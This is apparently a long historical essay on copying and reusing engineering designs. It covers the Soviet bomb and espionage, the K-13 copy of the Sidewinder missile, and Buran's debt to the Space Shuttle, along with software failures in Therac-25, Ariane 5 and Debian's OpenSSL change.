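Shamberg describes RDS-2 as a uranium bomb, but the Nuclear Weapon Archive describes it as a plutonium bomb. Plutonium is more likely, because Chernyshev identifies a later device, RDS-3, as the first to use enriched uranium. The accounts probably differ because "RDS-2" meant a planned uranium bomb in 1946. The government cancelled that bomb in 1948, and the designers then reused the name.

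### Spies and physicists

When the Soviet archives began to open, two former intelligence officers, Pavel Sudoplatov and Leonid Kvasnikov, claimed that the Soviet bomb was mainly the work of spies. The claim appalled the scientists, and Khariton and Smirnov rejected it in *The Khariton version* (1993), although Khariton had already admitted publicly that the first bomb was a copy. In a lecture summarised in *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), they pointed to the nuclear research that Soviet physicists had done before 1941, when there was no American design to steal.

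In 1994 they called the spies' contribution outstanding, but agreed with a statement from Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service that it had been subsidiary. The service had reason to claim more credit for its predecessors, so its statement carries some weight, though a state agency might also have found it convenient to praise the nation's scientists.

Chernyshev considers intelligence paramount to the Soviet bomb project from 1941 to 1945 and Soviet research the main factor from 1946 to 1949. This fits the record fairly well, since Fuchs delivered the design in 1945 and the Soviets built the bomb afterwards. But Chernyshev also writes that the country succeeded in complete isolation and without any assistance, which contradicts his own report that 250 German specialists took part and that about 73% of the natural uranium the country had accumulated by 1949 came from Germany and Czechoslovakia.

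Everyone in this argument had a reputation or an institution to defend. Holloway, who is more detached, believes that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, but more slowly. Fuchs told them some things they could not yet have discovered themselves. For example, he warned them about an awkward property of plutonium before they had any plutonium to measure.

According to Shamberg, several publications estimate that using the American design saved about a year. It may have brought the test forward by less than that, because the plutonium was not ready until August 1949. The team finished the design in January 1949. If they had needed another year, they could still have tested a bomb only a few months later than they did, unless the new design had required more testing.

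That estimate covers only the design of the bomb, but intelligence also guided earlier choices. Kurchatov decided to concentrate on plutonium in 1943, after learning that the first American reactor had worked, and the first Soviet reactor apparently followed an American one too. Without this help, the plutonium might also have come later. Spying could save the Soviet Union some research and some wrong turns, but it still had to build an industry for the project, which by 1951 employed more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

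### How the Sidewinder reached the Soviet Union

Soviet engineers had a physical Sidewinder to work from, as they had with the B-29. In 1958 China and Taiwan fought over islands in the Taiwan Strait, and Taiwan's F-86 Sabres faced Chinese MiG-17s that, according to Fandom's *K-13 (missile)*, outperformed them. The United States gave Taiwan the AIM-9B, an early Sidewinder that steers itself towards the heat of a jet engine. According to the familiar story, one of these missiles struck a MiG-17 without exploding, the pilot flew home with it lodged in his aircraft, and China passed it to the Soviet Union.

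The last part of the story is too simple. According to *Maoism Goes Global*, which draws on the recollections of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and his son, China kept the Sidewinder until February 1959, when Khrushchev held back the instructions for the R-12, a ballistic missile he had promised to share. China then handed over the Sidewinder immediately, but the Chinese had taken it apart and the guidance system was missing.

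This is hard to reconcile with the usual date. Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024) dates the copy's entry into limited service, as the K-13, to 1960, two years after the Soviet Union obtained the original. If Khrushchev remembered correctly, either the engineers had less than two years or they already had another missile.

The missing guidance system also suggests another delivery. Soviet engineers particularly admired the Sidewinder's homing head, so they must have had one to examine. Perhaps the Chinese handed it over later, or it came from a second missile. A single Sidewinder taken from one fighter and sent promptly to Moscow cannot account for all of this evidence.

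A dud could have stuck in the fighter. But a missile that missed its target and landed in soft ground would have been just as useful to the Chinese, and Khrushchev's complaint about the missing parts is consistent with either account. A photograph of the damaged aircraft or a report from its unit would be much better evidence than another retelling.

### What came with the missile

The K-13 inherited the Sidewinder's short range. Fandom lists it as 1.0 to 3.5 km, and a jet flying at 1,000 km/h covers the longer distance in about 13 seconds. Like the AIM-9B, the early K-13 could detect little except a hot exhaust, so the pilot had to get behind his target before firing. Careful copying could not have removed that limit, because it came from the sensor the Americans had built the missile around.

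Soviet engineers had made infrared homing heads before, but theirs were much larger than the Sidewinder's. They also found the American steering and stabilisation better than their own. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, an engineer at Vympel, the design bureau responsible for the K-13, called the Sidewinder "a university offering a course in missile construction technology." He said it changed how they approached later missiles, according to Amusing Planet.

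The missile's limits spread with the copies. The K-13 became the main short-range missile of the Soviet and Warsaw Pact air forces, and countries including Cuba, India and Vietnam used it. Romania and China manufactured their own versions. China's was a copy of the Soviet copy of the Sidewinder that China had captured.

Soviet designers improved the K-13 over the years, and from about 1974 the R-60, a lighter missile of their own design, began to replace it. The K-13 had been the standard short-range missile for about fourteen years, while a better bomb had replaced RDS-1 after only two. This was partly because the two weapons were used differently. The first production RDS-1 bombs, built in 1950, never went to the armed forces, and the laboratory stored them disassembled. Air forces had thousands of fighters to arm, and the K-13 was good enough to keep.

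### Whether the redesigns needed the copies

The Soviet bomb and missile teams both copied a design first and redesigned it later, as Tupolev had done and as Moonshot AI later did with the architecture it took from DeepSeek. This order alone does not prove that copying made the redesigns possible.

The Soviet designers' own bomb, RDS-2, probably didn't depend on their copying the American one first. They were experimenting on their own design more than a year before the copy, RDS-1, exploded, and in 1949 four of them set out calculations and test results that showed their design to be superior. Khariton and Smirnov wrote that the decision to copy had slowed this work. RDS-2 did need the plutonium plants, laboratories and test range built for the first bomb, but an original first bomb would have needed them too. The copy's only unique advantage was an early success with a proven design.

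It is difficult to say how much building the copy first delayed RDS-2. The Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes the two-year gap between the RDS-1 and RDS-2 tests largely to the rush for the first bomb, which left the Soviet Union with an inefficient and dangerous production system to fix. An original design built in the same rush would have left the same problems.

The missile designers owed more to the American original. But Sokolovskiy praises what they learned by studying the Sidewinder, and they could have studied it without putting a copy into production. Manufacturing the copy may have taught the factories things the designers could not learn by examining the missile, as manufacturing the Tu-4 had, but he does not separate the lessons of studying the missile from those of manufacturing it.

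The success of the K-13 also encouraged Vympel to copy again when it had less to gain. Some years later, Soviet engineers argued over whether to reproduce the longer-range American Sparrow missile as the K-25 or use the Soviet-designed K-23. *Rocket K-25 ("product 370")*, a translated Russian account, describes Vympel's head, A. L. Lyapin, as captivated by his bureau's success with the Sidewinder. But the Sparrow he wanted to copy was easier to jam than the K-23, and the Americans were already finishing a better version. The Soviet air force adopted the K-23.

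## The Soviet space shuttle: an American layout with changed propulsion

The Soviet Union developed a space shuttle, Buran ("Snowstorm"), between 1976 and 1988. Unlike the Tu-4, a near-exact copy of the B-29, Buran was only a partial copy of the American Space Shuttle. Soviet engineers kept most of the Shuttle's shape but redesigned its propulsion. Buran had no counterpart to the booster joint whose failure destroyed the Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, but its fragile heat shield still sat beside the fuel tank, as it did on *Columbia*, which was lost in 2003.

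American crews travelled in the orbiter, a winged spacecraft that glided back to a runway. At launch the orbiter hung on the side of a large tank of liquid hydrogen and oxygen, which fed the three main engines in the orbiter's tail. Two solid-fuel boosters, one on each side of the tank, provided most of the thrust for the first two minutes.

### Why Soviet leaders wanted a shuttle

Soviet analysts did not believe NASA's promise that the Shuttle would make launches much cheaper. Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed the leading Soviet space research institute, recalled that the Americans planned to go from launching less than 150 tonnes a year to launching 1,770 tonnes and bringing 820 tonnes back. His institute calculated that the Shuttle would save nothing, so he concluded that it had a military purpose, according to The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*. His researchers suspected that the Americans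 wanted to test laser weapons in orbit and bring them back to Earth for adjustment. The institute was right that the Shuttle would not save money, but it misread the motive because the Americans had believed their own mistaken cost estimates.

In June 1974 six Soviet institutes jointly concluded that a vehicle like the US Space Shuttle made little economic sense for the Soviet Union. The government ordered one anyway on 17 February 1976 and told the Ministry of Defence to set the specifications. The vehicle had to carry 30 tonnes into orbit and bring back 20, close to the Shuttle's planned capacity. Soviet leaders copied these requirements without knowing the reasons for them. Chladek writes in *A Brief History of the Soviet Space Shuttle Buran, Part One* that the Soviet military did not know what the US Air Force wanted the Shuttle for but assumed it must be important.

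Several veterans of the programme later traced the decision to a study by Moscow's Institute of Applied Mathematics, which warned that a Shuttle could dive into the atmosphere and drop a nuclear bomb on the city. But the institute's director signed the study on 24 March 1976, five weeks after the government's decree. Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, who led the design of Buran's airframe, called it nonsense.

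### Why the engineers kept the American shape

Engineers who had worked on the Soyuz capsule opposed wings, which are heavy and hard to protect from the heat of re-entry. They proposed a wingless craft that would come down under parachutes and fire rockets just before landing. It would have carried nearly three times the Shuttle's payload. But a safe landing would have depended on a rapid series of operations, and ground crews would have struggled to move such a large craft if it landed in the wrong place.

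Wings also let an orbiter steer further to either side of its path, a distance called its cross-range. The US Air Force wanted enough cross-range for a Shuttle to return to its Californian launch site after a single polar orbit, by which time the Earth's rotation would have carried the site well to one side of the Shuttle's path. Soviet planners asked for up to 2,000 km, according to Naboishchikov's *Main Aspects of BURAN Orbiter Aerodynamic Designing*. They wanted crews to be able to reach Soviet territory from as many orbits as possible, and after the first orbit in an emergency. Chladek thinks such a wide country could probably have managed with less, but it had no other launch and landing complex as large as Baikonur.

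NASA and the US Air Force had studied more than 64 configurations between 1968 and 1972. Engineers at NPO Energia, the design bureau in charge of the Soviet programme, looked for a better one but found none, according to Astronautix's *Buran*. They saw no sense in choosing an inferior shape just because it was original. On 11 June 1976 the programme's chief designers settled on a winged orbiter.

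It is less clear how much of the shape was Soviet work. Naboishchikov, who worked at the bureau that designed the airframe, says it followed from the requirements and Soviet experience. The CIA concluded in 1985 that NASA documents, which Soviet agents had apparently obtained from commercial databases, had saved the Soviet Union years of research and testing. The Space Review's *Theft, the sincerest form of flattery* reports that the documents covered airframe designs, materials, flight computers and propulsion.

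Both accounts can be true. Naboishchikov starts from a cargo bay 4.6 m wide and 18 m long, nearly the same as the Shuttle's 4.6 m by 18.3 m. Engineers who began with a bay that size, needed a long cross-range and had American design documents would probably arrive at something like the Shuttle even if they checked every step themselves. The two orbiters' wingspans differed by only 13 cm, according to buran.fr's *Systems's mains characteristics*.

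The engineers had to check the shape because changing the propulsion altered how the orbiter flew. Without heavy engines in the tail, its centre of gravity moved, and according to Naboishchikov the allowable range was only 2% of the fuselage length. The designers also moved the nose wheel further back. They tested many models in wind tunnels and launched one-eighth-scale models on suborbital flights.

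The Soviet designers were also following an unproven design. The Shuttle first flew in April 1981, nearly two years after they had fixed Buran's final layout. They could use the American analysis, but there were no Shuttle accidents to learn from yet.

### From OS-120 to Buran

The first winged design, OS-120, was close to the Shuttle. Later versions differed mainly in where the engineers put the engines.

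| Design | Orbiter | Main engines | Boosters | Position of orbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-120 (1975) | Winged | Three, in the orbiter | Four, liquid-fuelled | Beside the tank |
| Wingless orbiter on the Vulkan rocket (1974–76) | Parachutes and landing rockets | In the rocket's core | Two to eight, liquid-fuelled | On top |
| OK-92 (January 1976) | Winged, with two jet engines | In the rocket's core | Four, liquid-fuelled | Beside the core |
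| Buran on the Energia rocket (final layout 1979) | Winged, unpowered landing | Four, in the rocket's core | Four, liquid-fuelled | Beside the core |

The boosters used liquid fuel because Soviet industry had no factories for the large segmented solid motors that the Shuttle used. It had produced only small, one-piece solid motors for missiles. Valentin Glushko, the head of NPO Energia, already had a powerful engine under development that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. The engineers reconsidered solid boosters but rejected them because of the lack of factories and because the segments would have been difficult to transport.

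The Soviets also moved the main engines from the orbiter to the rocket largely because of what their industry could build. No Soviet rocket had yet flown with a hydrogen engine, and the largest one under development had less than a fifth of the thrust of the Shuttle's. Glushko thought his engineers could develop a big enough hydrogen engine in time, but not a reusable one. There was no reason to bring a disposable engine back from orbit, so he could leave it on the rocket.

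He also wanted a rocket that could fly without the orbiter, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Buran reusable orbiter*. Energia could lift about 100 tonnes of other cargo, whereas the Shuttle could carry only what fitted in its bay. According to National Geographic, the designers also expected a disposable rocket to save money, but RussianSpaceWeb quotes an estimate of 270 million roubles to launch about 20 tonnes on Energia with Buran, against 5.5 million for a similar load on the existing Proton rocket. A reusable engine would not have closed most of that 49-fold gap.

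Once the main engines were on the rocket, the orbiter no longer had to hang beside it. The Vulkan design put the orbiter on top, which avoided sideways loads and made the rocket lighter. But the engineers moved it back to the side, and the rocket, once strengthened for the new loads, could lift only half as much as Vulkan. Boris Gubanov, who ran the programme from 1982, argued that side mounting let separate teams develop the rocket and the orbiter independently. *USSR Launcher Technology* (Jones, 1990), a briefing for the American engine maker Rocketdyne, summarises his argument. Aerodynamics probably mattered too, because large wings at the nose of a rocket tend to push it off course.

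The jet engines in the OK-92 design had the clearest safety purpose, because they would have let a crew that met bad winds or missed its approach fly around and try again. The designers eventually judged the engines too complicated and left them off the orbiter, according to Aerospaceweb's *Soviet Buran Space Shuttle*.

None of these accounts gives safety as the reason for the liquid boosters or for moving the main engines. Most are by later writers, so safety may have mattered more than they suggest. In *Aerospace Transport Systems* (Lozino-Lozinsky and Bratukhin, 1997), Lozino-Lozinsky recalls that the head of the government's Military-Industrial Commission paid particular attention to safety. But the shortage of suitable factories is enough to explain why the engineers chose liquid boosters, and they did so a decade before *Challenger* exposed the danger of solid ones.

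### The joint that destroyed *Challenger*

On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint between two segments of *Challenger*'s right-hand booster. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed the joint. The leak caused the fuel tank and the orbiter to break up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

The Shuttle's boosters had such joints because each held about 475 tonnes of solid propellant, far too much for the manufacturer to send across the country by rail in one piece. Energia's boosters also travelled by rail, and the width of the railway determined their diameter. But they used liquid fuel and travelled empty, weighing between 25 and 35 tonnes each, and ground crews added more than 300 tonnes of propellant to each at the launch site. No one had to divide the propellant into segments, so Energia could not fail the way *Challenger*'s booster did.

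Energia's boosters could fail in other ways, because each relied on a turbopump to force kerosene and oxygen into four combustion chambers at about 240 times atmospheric pressure. Solid boosters need no such pumps. The engine, the RD-170, was slow and difficult to develop. According to Astronautix, cooling the chamber walls sometimes seemed impossible, and finished rocket stages stood waiting for engines. Energia was due to fly in 1983 but first flew in May 1987.

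The hydrogen engine was easier to develop than the RD-170, according to Astronautix, and its designers had started from the specifications of the American engine. This is weak evidence that copying made the work easier, because the RD-170 had to produce much more thrust and survive ten flights. Chladek describes the hydrogen engine's development as long and difficult too.

Jones counted 29 flights of the RD-170 or its close relative by June 1990, 21 of them on the smaller Zenit rocket and eight on Energia's two launches. That October, the engine of another Zenit failed seconds after lift-off, and the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad. Energia needed four of these engines and four hydrogen engines to work at once, so the risks added up, much as they do when an engineer makes several design changes at once.

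One advantage of liquid engines is that a computer can shut them down in an emergency. The first ground firing of Energia's hydrogen engines was meant to last 20 seconds, but the control system stopped them after 2.58 seconds because a turbine was slow to reach speed. The Shuttle's main engines could shut down in the same way, but nobody could stop its solid boosters once they were burning.

### The heat shield that mattered on *Columbia*

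A piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during its launch on 16 January 2003 and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. When the orbiter re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the hole, and the orbiter broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

Buran's designers kept the layout that made a similar accident possible. The orbiter hung beside a core stage that held about 600 tonnes of liquid oxygen and 100 tonnes of liquid hydrogen, almost the same amounts as the Shuttle's tank. Ice forms on tanks that cold unless engineers insulate them, and falling ice or insulation could have hit Buran's heat shield, which, like the Shuttle's, consisted mostly of brittle tiles.

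Moving the main engines had made it possible to mount the orbiter on top, as in the Vulkan design, clear of anything that fell from the tank. The engineers gave up this chance to remove the hazard when they returned Buran to the side. There is no evidence that they recognised the danger and accepted it.

Buran had the same arrangement as the American shuttle, but not necessarily the same probability of an accident. That would depend on how well the insulation stuck to Energia's tanks, which could vary with the foam used, and on how hard a blow the wing could withstand.

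### Crew escape and automatic landing

Neither orbiter had a good way for a full crew to escape from an exploding rocket. A small capsule such as Soyuz sits on top of its rocket, and an escape motor can pull it away. NASA installed two ejection seats for *Columbia*'s first four flights, but not for the larger crews that followed. After the *Challenger* disaster, it added a pole to help astronauts bail out of an orbiter in a steady glide, but it would not have saved the crew of either *Challenger* or *Columbia*.

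Soviet designers also planned ejection seats for the first crews. But Buran had room for ten people, four on the upper deck and six below, and the six could not have ejected through the cabin above them. Because the engines in its liquid boosters could shut down, a crew would have had more chance to abandon a launch early. Soviet mathematicians worked out emergency flight paths, including a return to the launch site, but none would have helped if the rocket had exploded without warning.

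Buran also inherited the Shuttle's unpowered landing. Naboishchikov notes that the descent from 20 km took less than ten minutes and that the orbiter had to land accurately on the first attempt.

Soviet engineers responded by automating the landing. They adapted two Tu-154 airliners to imitate Buran's handling. These made 140 flights, including 69 automatic landings, before Buran went into space. A jet-powered test version of the orbiter flew 24 times and made its first fully automatic landing in February 1987. NASA never landed a Shuttle fully automatically in 135 missions, according to Space Odyssey Hub's *You have arrived · The Shuttle Era*.

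The main benefit of automatic landing was that Buran could make its first flight without a crew. The Shuttle carried two astronauts on its first orbital flight, and a serious defect could have killed them. Automatic landing would not have saved *Challenger*, which broke up during launch, or *Columbia*, which broke up during reentry.

### The flight of 15 November 1988

The first attempt to launch Buran, on 29 October 1988, ended 51 seconds before lift-off, when an automatic system detected a problem. On 15 November Energia carried it into space from Baikonur. Buran orbited the Earth twice and landed 206 minutes after launch, RussianSpaceWeb reports. On its approach it alarmed spectators by turning sharply away from the runway. It touched down within 15 m of the planned point along the runway and 5 m to the side, in a wind that Lozino-Lozinsky put at 25 m/s.

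Inspectors found six of the 37,500 tiles missing and about a hundred damaged, according to TASS, while *Condition of the heat shield*, a page on the Buran-Energia website, gives seven lost out of 38,600. By either count, fewer than one tile in 5,000 came off, but the location of a gap can matter more than the number of tiles lost. Three of the seven had been next to each other on the left wing, so their loss exposed a larger single patch than three scattered tiles would have. The orbiter survived, but it might not have if that patch had been in a hotter place.

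The flight did not test everything a crew would have needed. Engineers had not checked out the life-support system, and the cockpit displays had no software, according to Astronomy Now. Buran never flew again, because money for the programme ran out after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Buran's one successful flight is very weak evidence that it was safe. The Shuttle lost two orbiters in 135 missions, or about 1.5%. If Buran's only flight had carried the same risk, it would have had a 98.5% chance of surviving. At ten times that risk, the chance would still have been about 85%.

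To show with 95% confidence that Buran's risk was no higher than the Shuttle's, its operators would have needed n flights without a loss, where

(1 − 2/135)^n ≤ 0.05.

The smallest such n is 201. Even a couple of dozen flights could have been falsely reassuring, since the Shuttle had completed 24 missions without losing an orbiter before *Challenger*'s final launch.

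## Reused and altered software: Therac-25, Ariane 5 and Debian

Software engineers can put too much trust in years of trouble-free use, as NASA did with 24 safe missions before *Challenger*. The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its maker had reused software from older machines but left out the hardware that had kept a fault in that software from hurting anyone. Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on its first flight on 4 June 1996 because of guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The failure in Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, came instead from changing sound code. In 2006 one of its maintainers removed a line from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and for about 20 months Debian computers produced secret keys that an attacker could guess.

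### From the Therac-6 to the Therac-25

Machines like the Therac-25 treat shallow tumours with a beam of electrons. For deeper tumours, they fire the electrons at a metal target to produce X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, and the French company CGR built two earlier models together, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, by adding a minicomputer to older CGR machines. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the computer only made these models more convenient. The hardware could work without it and kept its interlocks, which physically stop the beam when something is out of place.

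AECL developed the Therac-25 alone and designed it around the computer. It decided not to duplicate all of the Therac-20's hardware interlocks and independent safety circuits, and relied on software for much of their work. One programmer wrote the code over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program. AECL also borrowed routines from the Therac-20 for electron treatment, but its quality assurance manager apparently did not know this.

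In March 1983 AECL analysed the safety of the Therac-25 but excluded programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number. Clinics installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada.

### One overdose, from keystroke to patient

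A turntable inside the Therac-25 carried the equipment for each kind of treatment. For electrons, it moved magnets into place to spread the beam over a safe area. For X-rays, it put the metal target and a cone-shaped filter in the beam's path. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current as electron treatment. A patient would be in great danger if the machine produced the X-ray current while the turntable was set for electrons.

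On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment, 180 rads of electrons to his upper back. (The rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation.) Leveson and Turner reconstruct what happened from AECL's description of the code and the operator's testimony:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She filled in the rest of the form and reached the bottom of the screen. The program began to load the X-ray settings and adjust a set of magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
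2. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. She was back at the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over.
3. The program checked for such edits only while a certain marker was on, and it switched the marker off after adjusting the first magnet. It therefore missed her correction and kept the X-ray settings for the beam.
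4. A separate routine did read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. Nothing in the program compared the turntable's position with the beam settings.
5. The screen showed "beam ready", and she pressed "B" to start. The machine stopped almost at once with the message "Malfunction 54". It displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested, because the radiation had overwhelmed its detectors.
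6. The machine treated the fault as a minor pause, so she pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did. The beam came on again.

Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at once.

The patient felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second burst struck him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom did not work. She learned something was wrong only when he pounded on the door. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose. He lost the use of his left arm and both legs and died five months later from complications of the overdose.

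The operator's reaction was reasonable given her training. Her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose virtually impossible. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, up to 40 times a day at another clinic, and the operator's manual did not explain the error codes. AECL had also made fast corrections easier. Before it installed the first machine, operators had complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, so the company let them copy values with the return key instead of retyping them.

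AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine, failed to reproduce the error and reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. Four days after the hospital put the machine back into service, the same operator made the same correction while treating a man for skin cancer on his face. The patient died three weeks later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type quickly.

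### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked for the same fault in his Therac-20. He had noticed that whenever a new class of students began using the machine, it blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then ran normally for months. New students made unusual mistakes and unusual corrections. Borger found that certain sequences of edits coincided with the blown fuses, and he traced the blown fuses to the same software fault.

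When the fault occurred on the Therac-20, independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so it was only a nuisance. Because these circuits protected patients, nobody had a pressing reason to ask why the fuses kept blowing.

AECL's quality assurance manager had told a customer that the Therac-20 and Therac-25 programs were developed independently from a common base. That base was the Therac-6 program, but the Therac-6 produced only X-rays, so its operators could not have switched between modes. The fault therefore more likely came from the routines borrowed from the Therac-20 than from the Therac-6 program.

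### The toll

The doses the six patients received are uncertain. When clinics later simulated the faults, the results varied enormously between machines. Leveson and Turner report these estimates and outcomes.

| Accident | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of her arm and shoulder |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; would otherwise have needed a hip replacement |
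| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Lower than in the later Yakima case | Survived after surgery, with minor disability |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 in AECL's test | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April from complications of the overdose; already had terminal cancer |

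Three of the six patients died from their overdoses or related complications. Only the two Tyler accidents clearly involved the fault that Borger found in the Therac-20. The 1987 accident in Yakima had a different cause. The program checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. Instead of setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value, the program added one on each pass. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator apparently gave the "set" command at that moment, and the beam came on while the turntable was in a position meant only for aiming.

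If operators gave the command at random moments, the chance of hitting the dangerous pass would be 1 in 256. At that rate, a tester would have had to repeat the sequence about 180 times for an even chance of seeing the fault. The real chance was probably lower, because at 1 in 256 clinics would have had many more overdoses, unless operators seldom used the feature. Nobody has shown whether this fault came from the older machines.

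The causes of the first three accidents remain unknown, although an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspected that the counter also caused the Hamilton accident. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and tested the software. The lawyers in one case could not find out what training the programmer had.

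### Ariane 5's first flight

The loss of Ariane 5 is much better documented, because the heads of the European and French space agencies appointed an independent board within days (ESA, *Ariane 501*, 1996). The investigators recovered both guidance units from the swamp and savanna around the launch site in French Guiana, read the data stored in their memories, and then reproduced the failure in a simulation.

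Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, one active and one on standby, to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software was almost the same as on Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fatal error occurred in software that aligned the unit before launch by finding the directions of gravity and north. These calculations make sense only while the rocket stands still.

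On Ariane 4, the designers kept the alignment function running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could then resume it without repeating the normal alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function, but the developers kept it.

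Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. The alignment function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on that speed, as a 64-bit floating-point number. It then converted the value to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value became too large to fit, and the conversion produced an error.

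The programmers had not protected this conversion, so the unit handled the error as it did any fault, by reporting it and shutting down the processor. The standby unit failed first. The active unit, which ran the same software and measured the same motion, failed about a twentieth of a second later and sent a diagnostic pattern instead of flight data. The rocket's main computer treated the pattern as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the oncoming air tore the boosters from the main stage. Their separation triggered the self-destruct system at an altitude of about 4 km.

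### How a safe assumption became a defect

Before Ariane 4 flew with this software, its engineers examined the conversions and identified seven variables that might cause such an error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected because they judged that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Protecting all seven would also have added to the processor's load, which they wanted to keep below 80%.

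A rough calculation shows why horizontal bias was safe on Ariane 4. Suppose the value was proportional to horizontal speed and was therefore five times as large on Ariane 5 at every moment. Ariane 5 reached the limit after 30 seconds. Ariane 4 would have reached it after 5 × 30 = 150 seconds if the value rose steadily, or after 30 × √5 ≈ 67 seconds if it rose with the square of time. In either case, the alignment function would have stopped first, at 40 seconds.

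Leaving the conversion unprotected was thus sensible on Ariane 4, and no number of Ariane 4 launches could have revealed a problem. It became a defect only when the developers moved the software to a faster rocket. They did not check the unprotected variables against the new trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

The developers said they kept the function for commonality between the two rockets. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board presumed they believed it was "not wise to make changes in software which worked well on Ariane 4". This presumed reasoning closely resembles Intel's case for exact copying.

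The reuse would not have met Intel's rule, however, because the rule also covered a process's surroundings. Ariane's developers copied the software exactly but put it in a rocket that flew a different trajectory. Trajectory matters at least as much to software that measures motion as the length of a cooling hose does to a chip factory.

The decision to shut down the processor also came from an assumption that had worked before. Ariane's engineers designed their backups for random hardware faults, which seldom affect two units at once, but identical units will make the same software error together. The board thought the units could have kept sending their best estimates, and recommended that no sensor should stop sending them.

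### The line that Debian removed

A secret encryption key is useful only if nobody can predict it. OpenSSL therefore keeps a pool of unpredictable data, such as noise collected by the operating system, and uses it to generate random numbers for new keys. Programmers call this unpredictability entropy. Debian's volunteers adapt OpenSSL and thousands of other programs to their operating system, and other systems, including Ubuntu, build on Debian's versions.

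Debian's *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006) records Richard Kettlewell's report of 19 April 2006 that OpenSSL's random number generator triggered warnings in Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors. The generator was reading memory that no program had yet filled with a known value. This is usually a mistake, but OpenSSL's developers had done it on purpose in case the leftover contents added a little unpredictability. The warnings were still a problem for other programmers, because hundreds of false alarms can hide a genuine error. Debian's maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, therefore had a good reason to want a change, and arguably a safety reason.

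Roeckx traced the warnings to two lines of code that looked almost identical. LWN, a Linux news site, explains that they appeared in different functions. One was in the function that returns random numbers, and it mixed in whatever was already in the memory where those numbers would be written. OpenSSL didn't need this line, and its developers had already provided a setting to switch it off. The other was in the function that adds data to the pool, so nearly all the entropy passed through it.

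On 1 May 2006 Roeckx asked OpenSSL's development mailing list what people thought of removing both lines. He admitted he did not know what effect this would have on the generator. Ulf Möller, who had an OpenSSL email address, replied: "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." Another reader mentioned that the existing setting already silenced the warnings. Roeckx removed both lines, and the generator stopped adding new data to its pool but still counted it as added.

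The only input that still varied much between runs was the process ID, the number Linux gives each running program, which ranged from 1 to 32,767. Cox (2008) explains in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* that the program that makes keys for secure remote login could produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size. That is about 15 bits of unpredictability.

The exact number depends on what is counted. The Debian Wiki gives 98,301 possible streams of random numbers, 32,767 for each of three kinds of processor. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, generated 294,912 keys for each key size, because the key also depended on the version of OpenSSL and on whether the user had a file of saved random data. An attacker could generate all the keys in hours or days and then look up the secret half of any of them.

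### Twenty months to discovery

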